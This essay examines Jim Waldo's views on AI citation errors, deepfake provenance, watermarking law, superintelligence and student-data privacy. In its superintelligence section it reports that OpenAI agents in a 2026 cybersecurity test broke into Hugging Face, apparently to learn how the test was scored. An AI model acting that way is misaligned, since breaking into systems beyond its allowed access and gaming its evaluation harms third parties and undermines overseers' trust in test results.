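Models may already have some of the information they need to do this. Zhong and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open model, just before it answered questions about who wrote various papers. That activity accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in the papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13 percent for the titles alone, so it reflected how well known a paper was. It is therefore at least plausible that ChatGPT's warnings about its code in 2023 carried real information.

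### False references in 2026

Without web search, models still invent a large share of their references. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested 26 models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They removed a reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4 percent of the answers, the models named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3 percent of their answers and got every detail right in 31.8 percent.

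The test was hard because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves published fabrications. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. Still, the errors look familiar. When models named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, they got the journal right 97 percent of the time but the authors only 52 percent. Usually the first author was correct and the others were invented.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2 percent, partly because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. When it did answer, 21.3 percent of its references were invented. Claude Opus 4.6 seldom declined, and 54.6 percent of its answers were entirely correct, the best result of any model. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false reference does, and an accuracy score alone doesn't account for that harm.

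Web search helps but doesn't remove the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten systems with search, most of them from 2025. Between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. In a further test, dead links fell below 1 percent when three models could check their own links with a simple tool. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

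These percentages count web addresses, so they are not directly comparable with those of Topaz and colleagues. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 full references on orthopaedics from the default version of ChatGPT-5 and reports that 7.13 percent were invented and fewer than half were entirely correct. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which covered cardiology, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, nine of them on a broad, emerging topic. This again fits Waldo's prediction about subjects on which little has been written.

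Other results are less encouraging. *GhostCite* (2026) found that online search had no consistent effect on invalid citations across models. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that some newer open-weight models, tested offline, gave more false references per answer than their predecessors because they cited much more. It suggests that developers trained these models to cite sources using a search tool, and that the models keep citing when they don't have the tool.

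OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4.2 percent on an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the announcement, OpenAI mostly discusses hallucination as a model's false claims about its own capabilities, so the scores may be weak evidence about citations.

### How to separate obscurity from controversy

A better test would use only questions with a documented answer and sort them into four groups.

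| | Settled | Controversial |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | The capital of a large country | A national crime figure that politicians dispute |
| Obscure | The third author of a rarely cited paper | The official vote count in a disputed local election |

Researchers could measure obscurity by searching the training text of an open model for each fact. They could measure controversy separately, by asking people with different politics the same questions and recording how much their answers differ. They would then ask one fixed version of the model every question, in a fresh chat each time, with web search off and then on. The model could say "I don't know", and the researchers would count correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

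The most important comparison for Waldo is between the two well-known groups. If the model is wrong on 10 percent of the settled questions and 20 percent of the controversial ones, with 400 questions in each group, the gap is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. If the error rates are about the same, his prediction about controversy fails for that model, even if his prediction about obscurity holds.

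## What Waldo has said about deepfakes, privacy and AI policy

Deepfakes were the only danger of generative AI that Waldo named in his April 2023 Harvard Online interview. They are synthetic images or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did. A reader can look up a doubtful reference, but a fake video often has no original to compare it with. Michael D. Smith had raised the subject first. He predicted that anyone with a smartphone would soon be able to make good deepfakes, and complained that technology companies encourage people to act first and think about the implications later.

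Waldo agreed about deepfakes and added that society would need new ways of handling the "provenance of information", the record of where it came from and how it has been altered. He didn't propose a method or a law, and only Smith made the complaint about technology companies.

### Signed records and watermarks

Engineers have two main ways to establish where a picture or text came from. The first is a signed record. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the result, along with details such as the time and the device. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file against its record. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so the record can also show how the file was edited.

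The record is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without one, and platforms often strip records from uploads. Most genuine footage has no record either, so a missing one proves little. A valid signature shows only which device or program signed the file. If someone films a fake video playing on a screen, the camera will still give the recording a valid signature.

The second way is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. One method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each step, then slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half before the model chooses among them. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the tokens from the favoured halves. In an ordinary passage of 200 tokens, about 100 will come from the favoured halves by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations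 above 100, which is strong evidence that the marked model wrote the passage. The same share in a 20-token passage, 13 tokens, is weak evidence.

A watermark can survive a screenshot, but paraphrasing a text or heavily editing an image may destroy it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can also switch the watermarking off. And a watermark doesn't show whether the content is true. A watermark on an invented reference would show that a chatbot wrote it, but not that the cited paper doesn't exist.

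The EU and California have passed laws requiring some marking of synthetic content. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way from August 2, 2026. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for plainly artistic or satirical work. The European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market.

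California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, takes effect on the same date and covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool that detects content made by their generators. Large online platforms must start showing provenance data to users in January 2027.

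A political campaign can leave a hidden mark in a synthetic video without telling voters that the video is synthetic. Voters will then find out only if a platform displays the mark or somebody runs a detector. Waldo was right that provenance would become a problem, and much of that problem is now getting people to use and display the marks.

### Superintelligence and the regulation of AI

Waldo's most direct statement about danger from AI itself is from October 2017. In *Projection and Confession*, Waldo (2017) gave two reasons for doubting that machines smarter than people would turn on them. First, he wasn't sure that machines come any closer to thinking as they get better at tasks. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim.

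Second, a machine that became conscious need not behave like a person. People want food, children and many other things that have nothing to do with intelligence. Waldo suspected that those who expect a superintelligent machine to enslave or destroy humanity are revealing what they would do in its position. Such a machine might attack, he wrote, but he thought it "just as likely to ignore us completely". The singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, was not among his worries. That same month, he called the fear "overblown" in *Hey Professor*, an interview with two student journalists for the Harvard Crimson (Edelstein and Golub, 2017).

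The second argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever machine will want power, but it is a poor reason not to worry. Waldo admitted that he didn't know what would motivate a superintelligent machine, and not knowing what a very powerful system will do is normally a reason for caution. If an attack were as likely as indifference, the danger would be enormous. His conclusion therefore has to rest on the first argument, his doubt that machines will ever think or be conscious, but a machine could do damage without thinking or being conscious.

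Events in 2026 have made this weakness clearer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is unrelated to hunger or ambition. Alexander Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* in 2026 that he hoped the episode had been a wake-up call. Waldo wrote his post nine years ago about programs that played Go, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

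In these texts, Waldo takes no position on licensing AI developers, who should pay when an AI system does harm, or special rules for the most capable models. His closest comments are about cyber conflict between states. In *Cyber war, cyber crime, and jurisdiction* (November 2017), he worried that countries take years to agree on a treaty, and that by then the technology has changed so much that the treaty is irrelevant.

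He thought it a larger problem that only governments were taking part in the talks. Companies such as Google and Apple build the technology, and he argued that no home government can fully represent their interests. He compared them to the East India Company and wanted them represented as powers in their own right. Waldo did not apply the argument to AI companies, though it would be easy to do so. He also did not discuss the obvious drawback, that companies included in the talks will try to weaken the rules that bind them.

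### What he has proposed on privacy

Waldo has much more definite views on privacy. They concern personal data and the laws that cover it, and are not proposals for AI policy.

The National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) contains the broadest set of proposals. Waldo and William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, led the committee that wrote it. The committee held that privacy depends heavily on context and that societies sometimes have to trade it against other goods. It called policy measures arguably the most important protection, ahead of technology. Medical information, for example, may get out through someone's decision to share it widely at least as often as through hacking.

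The committee found US privacy law a patchwork without consistent principles, and its main recommendations were these.

- The federal government should review all national privacy laws and regulations.
- Private companies should follow fair information practices, a set of principles for handling personal data that a federal department had published in 1973.
- Organisations should tell people that they might reuse their data for a new purpose. Consent procedures should allow for the human tendency to accept whatever the default is.
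- Congress should watch government use of private data brokers, which existing privacy laws left in a grey area.
- The country should have a national privacy commissioner or a standing commission, and governments at every level should have formal advocates for privacy. The committee's reason was that officials find the benefits of privacy less tangible than those of security or efficiency.
- People should have some means of redress when an organisation violates their privacy.

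Waldo's own later comments on companies are less settled. In a 2014 blog post, he wrote that Google and Facebook could do pretty much what they wanted with the data they gathered, as long as they didn't lie in their privacy statements. But in *Good service or privacy invasion…* (2017), he recalled a shop clerk who knew everything in his teenage wardrobe and dressed him well. He said an AI could offer the same service, and wondered whether people wanted to regulate such data partly because the situation felt creepy. He argued that no person at Google knew all that about him, and that its computers "no more know anything than submarines swim".

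This is a reason to be less embarrassed about one's data, but it doesn't remove the risk of harm. A lender's software can reject an applicant because of records that no human has read.

### How a privacy rule distorted a dataset

Waldo's work on student data shows how a sensible legal aim can go wrong in its technical details. US law protects medical and student records differently. In *Anonymity, Privacy, and Big Data*, Waldo (2014) explained that the medical law, HIPAA, lists items to remove, such as names and addresses. This makes it easy to tell whether a hospital has complied, but it is still fairly easy to identify patients by linking the remaining data to other sources. The student law, FERPA, is vaguer and, by his account, concerns whether a reasonable person could identify anyone. Waldo wondered whether that included his colleague Latanya Sweeney, an expert at identifying people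 from such data. He answered "Probably not", but then asked about all the students she had trained.

Harvard and MIT wanted to publish data on people who had taken their free online courses. They settled on k-anonymity, a standard that Sweeney had invented. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of potentially identifying details in it appears in at least k records. Suppose only one student in a course is a woman from Iceland, born in 1950, with a doctorate. Anyone who knows she took the course can find her record, so the researchers have to blur some of those details or delete her record. They chose k = 5, which Waldo later called the best interpretation of the law that he and his colleagues could find.

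*Privacy, Anonymity, and Big Data in the Social Sciences* (Daries, Reich, Waldo and colleagues, 2014) describes the release, which covered 16 courses. Daries and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to check the original results and ask new questions. By Waldo's account, the dataset covered more than 800,000 students. After releasing it, the team reran its original analyses on the de-identified version as a precaution and got significantly different results. Waldo wrote that it was no longer clear whether the public data would lead to good science.

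Waldo, in *Big Data and the Social Sciences*, explained the cause using a later and larger dataset from the same programme. It had 3,040,773 records, each about one student in one course, with 132 fields. The researchers judged that only six of the fields could help to identify someone:

- the course
- gender
- country
- year of birth
- level of education
- the number of posts in the course's public forum.

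They could generalise the data, for example by replacing a year of birth with a range of years, or suppress a record altogether. With only six fields to worry about, they expected to suppress few records, so they relied mainly on suppression. But it removed about 20 percent of the dataset, or some 600,000 records.

The deleted records were also the most interesting ones. Many people sign up for an online course and then do nothing, and their records look alike. Students who finish tend to differ, especially in how often they post, so their records are more likely to be unique. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 students finish a course, a rate of 5 percent. The researchers suppress 200 records, including those of 30 students who finished. The completion rate falls to 2.5 percent, or 20 of 800 students, even though the remaining records are unchanged.

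Generalising more would have saved some records, but generalisation mostly distorted the correlations between fields, whereas suppression mostly shifted averages. Waldo's preliminary conclusion was that no 5-anonymous version of the data was accurate enough to be scientifically useful.

In 2014, Waldo argued that if the law equates privacy with anonymity, researchers can protect privacy or do good science, but not both. His later work with Olivia Angiuli weakens that claim. They fitted the ranges more closely to the data and, instead of deleting rare records, added "chaff", synthetic records that share a rare student's identifying details but have the other fields filled at random from values in the whole dataset. This made the data 5-anonymous with almost no added bias. However, they had tried it on only one dataset, and Waldo stressed that k-anonymity does not guarantee privacy. A researcher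 later confirmed this by using LinkedIn to identify three students in a k-anonymous dataset published by edX, the platform hosting the courses, and found thousands more potentially vulnerable.

Waldo also considered changing the rule. Voting, for example, is private but not anonymous, because voters identify themselves at the polling station but nobody sees how they vote. Following a 2014 report by President Obama's science advisers, he suggested that the law could regulate how people use data rather than what form it takes. Researchers would share the original records, and auditors would find and punish anyone who misused them, including by identifying people. That would avoid the bias but would catch violations only after they had happened. It would also require tracking where data came from and where it went, a problem of provenance he later raised about deepfakes. He thought the real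 obstacle was political, because legislators would have to rewrite many of the laws that protect research subjects.

### How much policymakers need to understand

Waldo started his privacy course because of what he saw on the 2007 committee. In *Immoral, Illegal, or Creepy…*, Waldo (2013) recalled that people who knew about policy often didn't know about technology, while technologists had no idea how governments make policy. During the 2013 arguments over government surveillance, he found policymakers "pretty uninformed" about metadata, the internet and databases, and thought technologists were often just as uninformed about the law. The National Academies' *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007), the slides for a briefing on the committee's report, likewise calls for experts in the two fields to learn from each other.

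Waldo's course taught students to distinguish between the immoral, the illegal and the creepy. He applied these distinctions to a government database of everyone's phone records. He thought it was certainly creepy, left its legality to the courts, and considered its morality a harder question that depended on which trade-offs people would accept. His course at the Harvard Kennedy School compares European law, which aims to protect people from companies, with US law, which aims to protect them from the government. Students also work out which privacy problems have a technical solution and which need oversight or policy changes.

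None of this amounts to a list of what a legislator should know about AI. The Harvard Kennedy School goes further than Waldo in its plans for technology teaching, where it warns that a policymaker without technical knowledge "writes rules for systems they don't understand".

Pascal disagrees with that warning. He told Harvard Magazine that policymakers do not need deep technical knowledge of AI to regulate it. They should decide what the technology is for, then set incentives and hold companies accountable. He thinks elected officials' understanding of people and what matters to them should drive the rules. He also warns against waiting for perfect knowledge, as governments did with social media.

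Waldo's student data supports part of this. People could decide without statistics that strangers shouldn't be able to identify students, and his idea of punishing misuse is close to what Pascal recommends. But somebody still had to turn that aim into a test for datasets, and the test they chose damaged the research without reliably protecting the students. General technical literacy would not have prevented that. Waldo had co-chaired a national study of privacy, but even he learned of the damage by measuring it, and he was surprised that a fifth of the records were lost.

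So legislators can probably set the aim without much technical knowledge, as long as someone tests the proposed standard on real data before it becomes binding. They can likewise require labels on AI content without knowing how a hash works, but they should know that a screenshot removes a signed record before they decide what a missing label proves.
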